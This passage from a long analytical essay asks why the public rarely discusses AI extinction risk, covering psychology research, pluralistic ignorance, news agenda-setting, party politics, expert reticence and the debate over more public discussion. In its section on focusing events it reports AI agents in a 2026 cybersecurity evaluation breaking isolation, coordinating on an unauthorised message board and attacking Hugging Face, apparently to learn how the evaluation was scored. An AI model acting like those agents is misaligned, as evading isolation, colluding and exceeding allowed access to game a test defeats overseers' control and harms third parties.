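In November 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues argued that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise the public because people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They even suggested that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message.

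They infer all this from general psychology and do not test whether it holds for AI risk. They cite AI's low rank in polls and the lack of searches for "AI extinction" as confirmation, but both would also occur if people had heard the warnings and not believed them. When they tested messages, existential risk did worst, but they did not measure why people preferred some messages to others.

**Thoughts of death.** One explanation relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause anxiety, and that people protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something else. Everyone then rates essays that praise or attack their country. If the theory is right, those who wrote about death should favour the patriotic essay more strongly.

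This research has replicated badly. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories repeated one of the classic experiments with 2,220 people and could not reproduce the effect, whether or not the original researchers helped with the design. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* describes a heated debate over which data should count. The published version of *Many Labs 4* used 17 laboratories and 1,550 people after exclusions and still reported a failure to replicate. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more unsuccessful experiments, one in Norway and one in the United States. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, pooled their own attempts and found no overall effect significantly different from zero.

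Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, probably give the fairest verdict. They reviewed at least 643 studies using several statistical methods, which often disagreed. They concluded that some studies had found a real effect, but that most were too small to detect one reliably and many of the individual results may be spurious. They advised anyone planning a replication to assume a correlation of 0.18, which would mean that a reminder of death accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in people's responses (0.18 squared). Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) is harsher and says the review may discredit the theory for good.

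One part of terror management theory has held up better. *Registered Replication Report Study 3 From Trafimow and Hughes 2012* (Rife, 2025) reports that 22 laboratories with 3,447 participants succeeded in bringing death-related thoughts to mind. However, the effect was strongest with no delay, while terror management theorists had generally expected people to suppress such thoughts at first. The result fits poorly with the idea that people instantly push the subject away.

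Even a sound version of the theory would not clearly predict silence about AI. If reminders of death make people defend what they already believe, someone who already distrusts technology companies should become more hostile to them. The only direct evidence on AI also suggests that people don't respond by avoiding the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk, if development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70% after an event at Harvard. Estimates rose most among people who had known least about the subject. But people who choose to attend an event about extinction presumably mind the subject less than others do, so this doesn't show how everyone else would react.

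**Exponential growth.** People tend to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. If a quantity doubles every six months, it grows fourfold in the first year, from 1 to 4. Someone who expects the same gain of 3 every year will predict 16 after five years:

1 + 5 × 3 = 16, but the true figure is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Trippenbach and colleagues think this bias makes scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI, feel unrealistic. The bias is well established, but whether it affects opinion on AI is less clear. The Future of Life Institute's pollsters told respondents that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and few respondents believed it would happen quickly. Their doubt could be a failure of intuition, or a considered view that progress will run into limits, which even people who do the calculation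 correctly may hold. The bias also cannot explain why people who already think the danger is close keep quiet about it.

People remember information better when they connect it with themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The jump in searches after Adam Raine's death fits this explanation, because parents can easily imagine losing a child.

Trippenbach and colleagues raise a good objection to their own argument. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion even though its viewers had never experienced one. They reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many millions had lived through bombing in the Second World War. But most of the film's American viewers knew bombed cities only from pictures, and there are plenty of pictures of machines turning on humans. Trippenbach and colleagues think *The Terminator* and similar films make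 the danger look like fantasy. They may be right, but their explanation is hard to test if it allows familiar images to make one danger seem real and another seem like fantasy.

### What people think others think

The social explanations start with people underestimating how many others share their worry. Suppose seven of ten colleagues worry about a danger but only two mention it. The other five hear only two people mention it, conclude that few share their concern, and say nothing for fear of looking odd. One of the two then notices that nobody joins in and stops as well, which makes the concern look even rarer. This mistaken belief is called pluralistic ignorance, and the process by which silence leads to more silence is called the spiral of silence.

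Researchers have measured both how much people underestimate others' belief in climate change and how seldom those who care about it discuss it. The Los Angeles Times' *Want to do something about global warming?* (2019) reports that in a Yale University survey, the average American guessed that 54% of the population believed climate change was happening, when the true figure was 69%. The Rewilding Institute's *Is There a Climate “Spiral of Silence” in America?* reports that 54% of people who thought global warming important rarely or never discussed it with family and friends.

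Geiger and Swim (2016), in *Climate of silence*, tested whether people avoid discussing climate change because they underestimate how many others are concerned about it. In a pilot study, only 30% of 89 students at Pennsylvania State University realised that most of their fellow students were concerned. This may overstate the error a little, because the concerned students are a majority only if those who are "cautious" are included. When a separate group classified themselves, 36% chose one of the two most concerned categories and 39% chose "cautious".

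In the first main study, 305 students who did not doubt climate change imagined that conversation turned to the weather during a group project. They rated how likely they were to bring up climate change, from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely). Those who thought most students doubted climate change averaged −0.85, while those who knew that most were concerned averaged −0.23, so even the second group leaned slightly towards keeping quiet. Their beliefs about other students' views explained only about 3% of the variation in the answers, and their beliefs about the American public's views made no detectable difference.

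In the second study, an experiment, 194 students in classroom sessions gave their opinions with electronic clickers and then saw a fake graph of the results. In some sessions the graph showed that most of the class was concerned about climate change, and in others that most was unconcerned. The experimenter then announced a group discussion. Both doubters and concerned students were more willing to take part when they thought the class agreed with them. Telling students that concern was rising or falling had no effect, although the spiral of silence theory predicts that it should.

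In both studies, the students who felt outnumbered were afraid of seeming incompetent, not of being disliked. The same fear may keep people from bringing up AI, which is also a technical subject that few people feel expert in.

Outside the classroom, correcting the mistake has done much less. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025), surveyed 3,653 adults in 11 countries. Respondents underestimated the share of their compatriots with pro-climate views by between 7.5 percentage points (Indonesia) and 20.8 (Brazil). Telling them the true figure was "largely ineffective". It may have made them more willing to express their opinion, but the effect was tiny (0.05 standard deviations) and the range of plausible values included zero. These results are compatible with the classroom results if people care about the opinions of others in the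 room rather than those of the whole country.

Fear of disagreement also leaves much of the silence unexplained. In *The Relationship between Social Norms, Avoidance, Future Orientation, and Willingness to Engage*, 81% of respondents were very or somewhat willing to talk to family and friends about climate change, but only 23% did so several times a month or more. People may overstate their willingness in a survey, but many seem to stay silent more because they have no occasion to talk about it than because they are afraid to.

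Katy Wright and Sarah Irwin, sociologists at the University of Leeds, offer a different social explanation in the British Sociological Association's *(Why) do people self-silence?*. They found that people keep quiet to protect friendships and spare others' feelings. One participant said of a friend who found the subject boring, "I'd rather keep her as a friend and shut up about these things." Another avoided the subject in front of a son who didn't need "doom and gloom". These people knew what others thought and chose to keep quiet. Someone who thinks AI may end the world has at least as good a reason to keep quiet around their children.

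Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks people to guess how many others worry about AI. The nearest result is from *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (Syropoulos, 2025), which reports that Americans underestimate how much others care about future generations. They may well make the same mistake about AI, but the consequences might be milder than for climate change. Climate change divides Americans by party, so raising it can start an argument. Eom and colleagues found that 84% to 87% of Republicans, Democrats and independents alike saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. A person who brings up AI's risks is therefore less likely to meet hostility, though listeners may well be bored.

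### The simplest explanation

People may say little about AI's risks because they think other problems are more urgent, or doubt that the danger is near. If so, their silence matches their beliefs, and there is nothing to correct. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of catastrophe, 40 years from now, can be sincerely concerned and still talk about their mortgage instead.

The climate research gives this explanation a good deal of support. In Wright and Irwin's survey, most of the people who were very concerned talked about climate change quite or very often, while most of the fairly concerned did so only every now and again. *Breaking the climate silence* (Orr, Borth and colleagues, 2025) used three waves of a national American survey and found that worry and perceived risk predicted how often people discussed global warming. People's views of what others believed and did also predicted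 this, as did how much they saw about global warming in the media, so this explanation is compatible with the social ones.

The same pattern may hold for AI. Among the lowest scorers on the Future of Life Institute's quiz, 70% said they were concerned about AI's long-term effects, although this group was more likely than others not to have thought about them. People with this kind of concern may express it sincerely when asked, but they probably wouldn't bring it up themselves. Respondents also thought superhuman AI was much further off than expert-level AI.

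The explanation works less well for the many voters in The Argument's poll who called extinction from AI likely but still put other issues first. Their answers are consistent only if they think extinction is far off or beyond anyone's control, or if they did not mean "likely" very literally. The explanation also fails to account for everyone who calls climate change important but rarely mentions it. Even so, it probably explains more of the silence about AI than any single psychological barrier, because it requires no special mechanism and most people's stated concern is mild.

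### What would start people talking

The explanations lead to different predictions.

| If people are quiet because... | They should start talking when... |
|---|---|
| The danger seems distant | AI harms them or someone they know |
| Feelings don't grow with the size of a disaster | They hear about one victim, more than when estimates of the death toll rise |
| They have limited room for worry | Prices fall or some other problem eases |
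| They feel powerless | A vote or a successful campaign shows that ordinary people can affect the outcome |
| They avoid thoughts of death | Warnings leave death out |
| They underestimate exponential growth | They see for themselves how much AI has improved in a year |
| They lack personal points of reference | The danger resembles something they have lived through |
| They think few others are worried | They learn that their own friends and colleagues are |
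| They want to protect relationships | Somebody else raises the subject first |
| Other problems seem more urgent | They come to believe that the danger is likelier or nearer |

An experiment could separate some of the explanations. Researchers could survey the staff of many workplaces, tell the staff at a random half of them how many of their colleagues worry about AI, and ask everyone a month later how often they had talked about it. If the informed staff talked about it no more than the others, pluralistic ignorance would be an unlikely cause of the silence. A serious accident would be a poor test, because it would make the danger closer, more vivid and more believable at once, and would give everyone an excuse to mention it.

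## Why the news media, parties and experts give the subject limited space

People who seldom bring up AI's risks may still discuss them just after hearing about them on the evening news or from a politician. How often they hear about the risks this way depends partly on editors and candidates, who have many other subjects to choose from, and partly on whether experts are willing to speak in public.

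### Competition for space

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the term in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the main issues were and compared the answers with coverage in the news sources available to them. The emphasis in the news matched the voters' judgements almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. McCombs and Shaw thought the news had much less influence on what people concluded about the issues. That distinction fits AI, since people can have a firm opinion about it without considering it one of the country's main problems.

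The Chapel Hill result could also mean that editors were covering what voters already cared about. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder tested this for their book *News That Matters* (1987) by editing television newscasts. After a week of broadcasts with extra stories about weak national defences, viewers considered defence a more important problem. Bruinsma and colleagues cite more recent Swedish research by Shehata and Strömbäck, who found that issues with heavy coverage tended to become more important to the public over time, but found no such effect for issues with little coverage. If the same holds for AI, a few more articles a year about catastrophe would probably not change its rank in the polls.

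Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988) that every newspaper, broadcast and legislative committee can deal with only so many problems at once. Problems therefore compete for space, and the most harmful ones do not necessarily get the most. Dramatic or novel problems have an advantage, at least until people tire of them.

Alec Tyson, a pollster at Ipsos, used much the same idea to explain why AI had not become a top national issue. Feiner (2026), in *AI backlash is coming for elections*, reported in April that more than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats in an Ipsos poll wanted AI development to slow down. Yet AI did not come near the top when Ipsos asked people what was on their minds. Tyson said there was "a certain amount of oxygen" for the top issues, and that most of it went to the economy and immigration. He said a new issue would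 need "a pretty acute or powerful concern" behind it to join them.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Feiner that job losses might create that concern as early as the summer. They had not by September, when few people in Gallup's poll named unemployment or jobs as the main problem.

Tyson's explanation works well for voters but less well for newsrooms. News sites published many stories about AI in the years after ChatGPT, so they had room for the subject, but they gave most of it to products, business, jobs and privacy. Stories about the gravest risks compete for space with other AI news as well as with news about food prices.

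### News follows events

A reporter has no obvious occasion to write about a 5% chance of catastrophe this century, because it isn't tied to any particular day. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Ninety percent concentrated on the present, and five were exclusively about the future. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and five mentioned mass job losses. In later news about systems like ChatGPT, coverage of regulation and security rose and fell with technical breakthroughs and policy debates, according to a study by Xian and others cited by Bruinsma and colleagues.

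A focusing event is a sudden, visible incident that pushes an issue up the public agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). Such events are rare and do obvious harm, or show that greater harm is possible. Officials and the public learn of them at about the same time, so the problem is hard to keep quiet. The attention rarely lasts. The economist Anthony Downs described a common pattern in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), in which people become alarmed, realise what a solution would cost, and then get bored or turn to a newer problem. Abortion's rise and fall in AP-NORC's polls after 2022 looks much like this.

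AI had an incident of this kind in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026).

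The break-in was sudden and seemed to show that something worse was possible, but most people did not come to see AI as a leading national problem. The share of people naming technology in Gallup's poll barely moved over the summer, and Quinnipiac found that opinions of AI's effect on daily life were much the same in September as in March. Nobody seems to have published a count of news stories about the break-in, so it is unclear whether newspapers neglected it or readers took little notice.

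Attention lasted longer among officials. On 16 November, four months after the break-in, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Other things happened in between, including public warnings by the heads of AI companies, so nobody can say how much of the autumn's political interest was due to the Hugging Face break-in.

Teenagers' suicides after long conversations with chatbots drew attention in a different way. Adam Raine died in April 2025, but most people first heard of the case in August, when his parents sued OpenAI. A lawsuit is easy for reporters to cover because it has a date, documents to quote and two opposing sides. The Raines' suit coincided with the jump in searches for "AI suicide", and within weeks Raine's father had testified to a Senate subcommittee and OpenAI had introduced parental controls. Politicians were still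 interested in April 2026, when Feiner described concern in both parties about how chatbot companions affect children.

The break-in involved hundreds of AI agents acting against their makers' wishes, which bears more directly on loss of control than a suicide does. But nobody died, and few people outside the industry had heard of the company that was attacked. Readers need some technical background to see why the break-in matters, while any parent can understand the Raines' loss. The suicides did not make AI a leading national problem either, but they did create steady pressure over how chatbots should treat children, a narrower question on which legislators could act.

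### Whom reporters quote

Reporters who cover AI depend heavily on the people who make it. Of the 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues sampled, 155 cited someone from a company and eight cited an activist. The team also recorded whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion, as its developers or sellers do. University researchers counted as having a stake if they were describing their own system.

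| People cited | Articles | Mostly about benefits | Mostly about costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

At least one person with a stake appeared in four-fifths of the articles:

52 + 115 = 167, and 167 ÷ 208 ≈ 80%.

An article's subject may explain both its sources and its tone, so the table does not prove that the sources determined the tone. A reporter covering a new product will naturally call the company, and a reporter covering a biased algorithm will call its critics. The newspaper matters too, since The Wall Street Journal published nearly half of the articles and was by far the most positive of the three. Reporters can also supply criticism themselves. Of the New York Times articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% were still mostly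 about costs, compared with 7% of such articles in The Wall Street Journal.

Even so, companies probably have a good deal of influence over which AI stories appear, because they decide when to release products and who gives interviews. In a study of Canada cited by Bruinsma and colleagues, Dandurand and colleagues found that mainstream media were reluctant to cover controversies about AI and that journalists were in a weak position relative to technical experts.

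People can raise a subject on opinion pages without waiting for an event, but few of those who raise long-term risk there hold any power. In Bruinsma and colleagues' Swedish sample, academics wrote most of the articles about long-term risk. Nine of the politicians' articles made no argument about risk, and three were about short-term risks. Bruinsma and colleagues thought this unusual for Sweden, where parties have traditionally done much to shape opinion. They cite Holmberg's finding that Swedish voters followed the views of their parties' representatives on computers and robotics in the 1980s and 1990s.

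### An issue neither party owns

Tyson told Feiner that people also tend to follow the positions of the political leaders they align with. American voters have had little to follow on AI, because neither party has persuaded many of them that it would handle the subject better. Political scientists say that a party "owns" an issue when voters trust it more than its rival on that issue, which gives the party a reason to keep talking about it.

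Between 27 February and 3 March, NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which party would do a better job on a range of issues. Some of the results follow.

| Issue | Democrats | Republicans | Both about the same | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 19% | 20% | 24% | 33% |
| The economy | 40% | 40% | 7% | 12% |
| Health care | 48% | 28% | 7% | 17% |
| Border security | 26% | 53% | 8% | 13% |

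The parties were also tied on the economy, and they talk about it all the time, so a tie alone does not keep an issue out of politics. But 80% of voters preferred one party or the other on the economy, and only 39% did on AI. A candidate who brings up AI therefore can't count on as many voters already thinking their side is better on the issue as on the economy, and has to start by explaining the party's position, if it has one.

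Other polls show different leaders. Fox News (2026) had Democrats ahead on AI by 51% to 46% in April, while Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll in September. Only 3% in the Fox poll gave any other answer, so nearly everyone who trusted neither party must have picked one anyway. Labow reports that when AP-NORC allowed "neither" as an answer later in September, 39% chose it, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. In the same poll, 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), so the Democrats had evidently gained little from this.

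Both parties are divided over AI. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks opposition to data centres, found that 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. Republicans led the effort to override state AI laws, but Feiner reports disagreement about it within both parties. A party leader who takes a clear side risks a quarrel with colleagues, and perhaps with donors, over an issue that few voters put first.

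Because no party has claimed AI as its issue, politicians also have an opportunity to do so. In an article that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, NBC described AI as "up for grabs". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who campaigns for AI safeguards, told Feiner that AI was "a great issue to run on" and that more politicians would take it up as they noticed how strongly the public felt. Carson has an interest in saying so, but he also conceded that people can't easily vote on AI while the candidates' positions are so alike.

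### The parties' supporters move apart

The parties' supporters had begun to differ by then, even if their leaders had not. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. In September 2026, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Later that month, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

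Pew and YouGov asked different questions, so their results do not show that the gap between the parties grew from one point to 24 in 15 months. The Axios Harris poll on companies' reputations is better evidence of change because it is repeated every year. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, and that by May 2026 Republicans had become more favourable and Democrats much less favourable.

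The change of government is a likely cause, because the Trump administration promoted AI and reversed earlier federal oversight. Opinions of AI may therefore partly reflect opinions of the president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows a similar reversal in confidence that the government can regulate AI. People usually trust the government more when their own party runs it.

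Competition with China also divides voters. In a Politico poll described in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind China. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the American lead. Republicans and Democrats still agree on other questions. AP-NORC found that similar shares of both wanted the government to make human control of AI and the protection of workers high priorities.

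So far, the parties' supporters disagree more about how urgent the danger is, and what to give up to reduce it, than about whether it exists. Sharper disagreement would probably bring more coverage, since political reporters write about conflict and voters would have a cue to follow. But it could make people judge AI's risks by which party talks about them, as Braman and colleagues expected with nanotechnology.

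### Why experts held back

Many experts did not want to speak publicly about the gravest risks, because they thought the danger was remote or believed that discussing it distracted from present harms. This left reporters and politicians with less material. In February 2023 the Swedish newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* published an article accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it published another, whose title means roughly "Scare talk about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, a computer scientist who later worked on the Swedish study with Bruinsma, co-wrote the second article. Other researchers examined it for the study to avoid a conflict of interest.

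Experts who did take the danger seriously had reason to fear ridicule. In the American newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied, the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and articles that did use them tended to criticise them as unrealistic or as hype. A young researcher who read such articles could reasonably conclude that warning of extinction would not help their career. Nobody knows how many researchers kept quiet for this reason, because outsiders cannot distinguish them from researchers who were unconvinced.

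There is stronger evidence that careers in the industry discouraged criticism. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 56% of the articles that cited a former company employee were mostly about AI's costs, compared with 30% of those that cited someone still at a company. Some of this difference must exist because critics are more likely to leave or to be dismissed, as Google dismissed the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. But when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he wanted to be able to speak freely about AI's dangers. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) that OpenAI had required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the report. The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, six of them anonymous, published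 *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which asked for protection for people who raise concerns.

Some AI safety advocates avoided publicity. They thought a few hundred researchers, executives and officials would decide how AI developed, and that persuading them privately was more useful than alarming the public. They also thought a public campaign might antagonise the researchers whose help they needed. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, questioned this caution in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She argued that people who feared AI had been too quick to dismiss the idea of slowing it down.

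The case for working with insiders had some merit. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, made a related point to Feiner in 2026, saying that what the public hears is "a little bit different from who actually has power". But insiders at competing companies have strong reasons to continue their work whatever they believe, and officials seldom impose costly rules that voters haven't asked for. Some advocates changed their minds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked mainly on technical research since the early 2000s, announced in January 2024 that it would prioritize policy and public communication.

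### The warnings of 2026

By late 2026 much of this reticence had gone, at least inside the leading companies. About ninety times as many of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July as had signed the 2024 letter. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Employees who repeat what the head of their company has said publicly risk much less than the anonymous signers of 2024 did, and reporters can hardly treat the idea as a fringe belief.

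These warnings also changed the effect of reporters' reliance on company sources. In 2021 and 2022, reporters who quoted the industry were mostly quoting people enthusiastic about a product. In 2026, quoting the industry brought warnings about loss of control into ordinary news stories. An Associated Press report on the AP-NORC poll, carried by Fortune, described the danger of AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern, and noted that company leaders themselves wanted a slowdown.

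A warning from a company is still easy to distrust. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the legislation that Amodei proposed in November "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Sacks may be right about who would benefit even if Amodei is sincere. Independent scientists and elected politicians could give the same warnings without that conflict of interest, but there is much less evidence that they have become more outspoken than there is for company staff. Companies also choose which dangers to talk about, and they have less reason to publicise harms that could get them sued.

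## Would more public discussion help? The arguments for and against

By late 2026 the heads of several AI companies were warning the public about AI, and most people said they were worried about its risks. People disagree about whether more discussion would make anyone safer. Some see it as the best check on powerful companies, while others expect it to bring panic, bad laws or another quarrel between the political parties.

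### A say for the people at risk

The simplest argument for discussion is that people should have a say in whether companies build something that may kill them or take their jobs. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, apply this to existential risk, a field both have worked in. They argue that choosing which risks to take depends on values as well as evidence, so experts should not choose alone. They want researchers to put their policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens and wait for approval.

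This argument holds even if the public makes worse decisions than experts, just as people have a right to vote even if they vote badly. But it supports only discussion that can affect a decision, because discussing AI doesn't give people a say if voters and legislators never act on those discussions.

Cremer and Kemp also think wider debate would improve decisions. They cite a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which members of a group take turns improving a solution. The best individual problem-solvers tend to use similar methods and get stuck at the same points, while a more varied group is more likely to include somebody who can find a further improvement. However, the model assumes that everyone recognises a better solution once somebody finds it. That is reasonable for questions like how AI is changing a school, where teachers and parents know things that engineers don't, but not for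 whether a training method has left an AI system with hidden aims, because even specialists disagree about how to tell.

### What happens when few people are watching

Trippenbach and colleagues start from the more practical claim that governments can't regulate AI effectively without public engagement. Political scientists have studied a general version of this claim for decades.

In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper examined rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan, which managers care about and few voters follow. Culpepper sums up the result as "business power goes down as political salience goes up." When voters ignore an issue, politicians lose little by leaving it to experts. Officials set up committees, companies supply many of the members, and reporters rely on business people to explain the subject. Once voters pay attention,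 a politician who gives the industry what it wants may lose votes.

A study by Mark Smith, described in American Affairs, supports the same conclusion. It covered more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the biggest spenders on lobbying, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Businesses seem to unite mostly on prominent issues, where politicians have most reason to listen to voters.

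Burstein (2014), in *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress*, studied a random sample of 60 policy proposals from the Congress of 1989 and 1990. Studies that include only issues with polling data can exaggerate the public's influence, because pollsters mostly ask about subjects that already interest people. Burstein found that voters can get their way in Congress, but mostly on the few issues they notice. Organised interests did not necessarily win on the rest, because most proposals drew too little political activity for it to matter much. But an AI company that opposes regulation may not need to win, because it benefits if a bill fails for lack of attention.

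Public attention doesn't guarantee that the public will win. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) describes how Swiss business lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay but won one on inheritance tax by arguing that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms. Voters can also follow only a few issues at a time, and they are less able to hold politicians to account when news outlets cover entirely different stories. On the other hand, an industry is weaker when it is divided. After the financial crisis, large British banks stopped defending their common interests and each fought for itself. AI companies also disagree about regulation, so governments may be able to play them off against one another.

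The AI industry is trying to influence policy. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* reports that technology leaders are putting tens of millions of dollars into super PACs (American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums), while employee-led groups that want more oversight have far less money. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that researchers from four universities analysed news articles about major AI events and identified 27 ways companies bend regulation to their own interests.

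Public attention seems to have had an effect already. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in October that AI super PACs were changing tactics after a backlash from both parties. Hardly anyone named technology as the country's main problem at the time, so an issue may put some pressure on the industry without topping the polls. But the super PACs may be just as powerful with their new tactics.

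### What could go wrong

Frightened governments sometimes make bad rules. Although Cremer and Kemp favour public debate, they describe a "Stomp Reflex" in which governments respond to a threat by taking emergency powers, which then become permanent. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions supported the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Fear of a sudden nuclear attack helped to justify letting the American president order a launch alone. Almost any measure can seem justified if the threat is human extinction. Bostrom has suggested that protecting civilisation from some future inventions might require constant worldwide surveillance, possibly with cameras and microphones that everyone has to wear.

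Cremer and Kemp think democratic oversight would prevent such measures. Nuclear secrecy supports their view, because the public had little chance to object. The Patriot Act fits it less well, because an elected Congress passed it while the country was paying attention. Legislators had little time to debate it, which suggests that discussion is more useful before a disaster than just after one.

Public fear can also make rules too strict. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many people consider the public far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. A similar reaction to AI could delay useful medicines, and nobody would know exactly which patients died as a result.

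Debate may also harden along party lines, as it has begun to do among American voters. Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, warns that AI politics "will be about politics, not AI". A party might support or oppose a safety rule because of who proposed it. However, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries that tested competing political messages about AI's economic effects and found less polarisation. The messages changed people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but they reduced support for extreme petitions and made people less willing to take political action. This suggests that debate might not put pressure on politicians, though messages about extinction might have different effects.

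Another worry is that attention speeds up a race to build the technology. Investors and generals who hear that AI could become powerful enough to destroy humanity also learn how powerful it could become. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI, had done more than anyone else to accelerate its development. But Yudkowsky's early readers were mostly people already interested in AI, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a wide public debate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives a simpler explanation for the recent boom, in which ChatGPT attracted investment that then made people more concerned. By 2026 governments and investors already considered AI important, so campaigners' warnings were unlikely to add much to their interest.

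Finally, people may reasonably leave technical risks to regulators they trust. Airline passengers don't debate metal fatigue, because aviation regulators have a long record and crashes are rare. Most people also left nanomaterials to regulators, apparently without great harm. But AI regulators have no comparable record, and much of the expertise they need is inside the companies they would regulate.

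### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that people can care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. As the title suggests, Price thinks a very large disaster deserves attention even if its probability is low.

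The charge of distraction could mean that hearing about extinction makes ordinary people worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three experiments, whose overall results were given earlier, had more than 10,000 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

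Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, others read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed in content more than in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. Not every experiment included all three questions.

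The headlines about existential risk had the following effects. The last column gives the chance of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
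| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

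The adjustment matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If they had tested each at the usual 5% level and the headlines had done nothing, they could still have expected three or four apparent effects:

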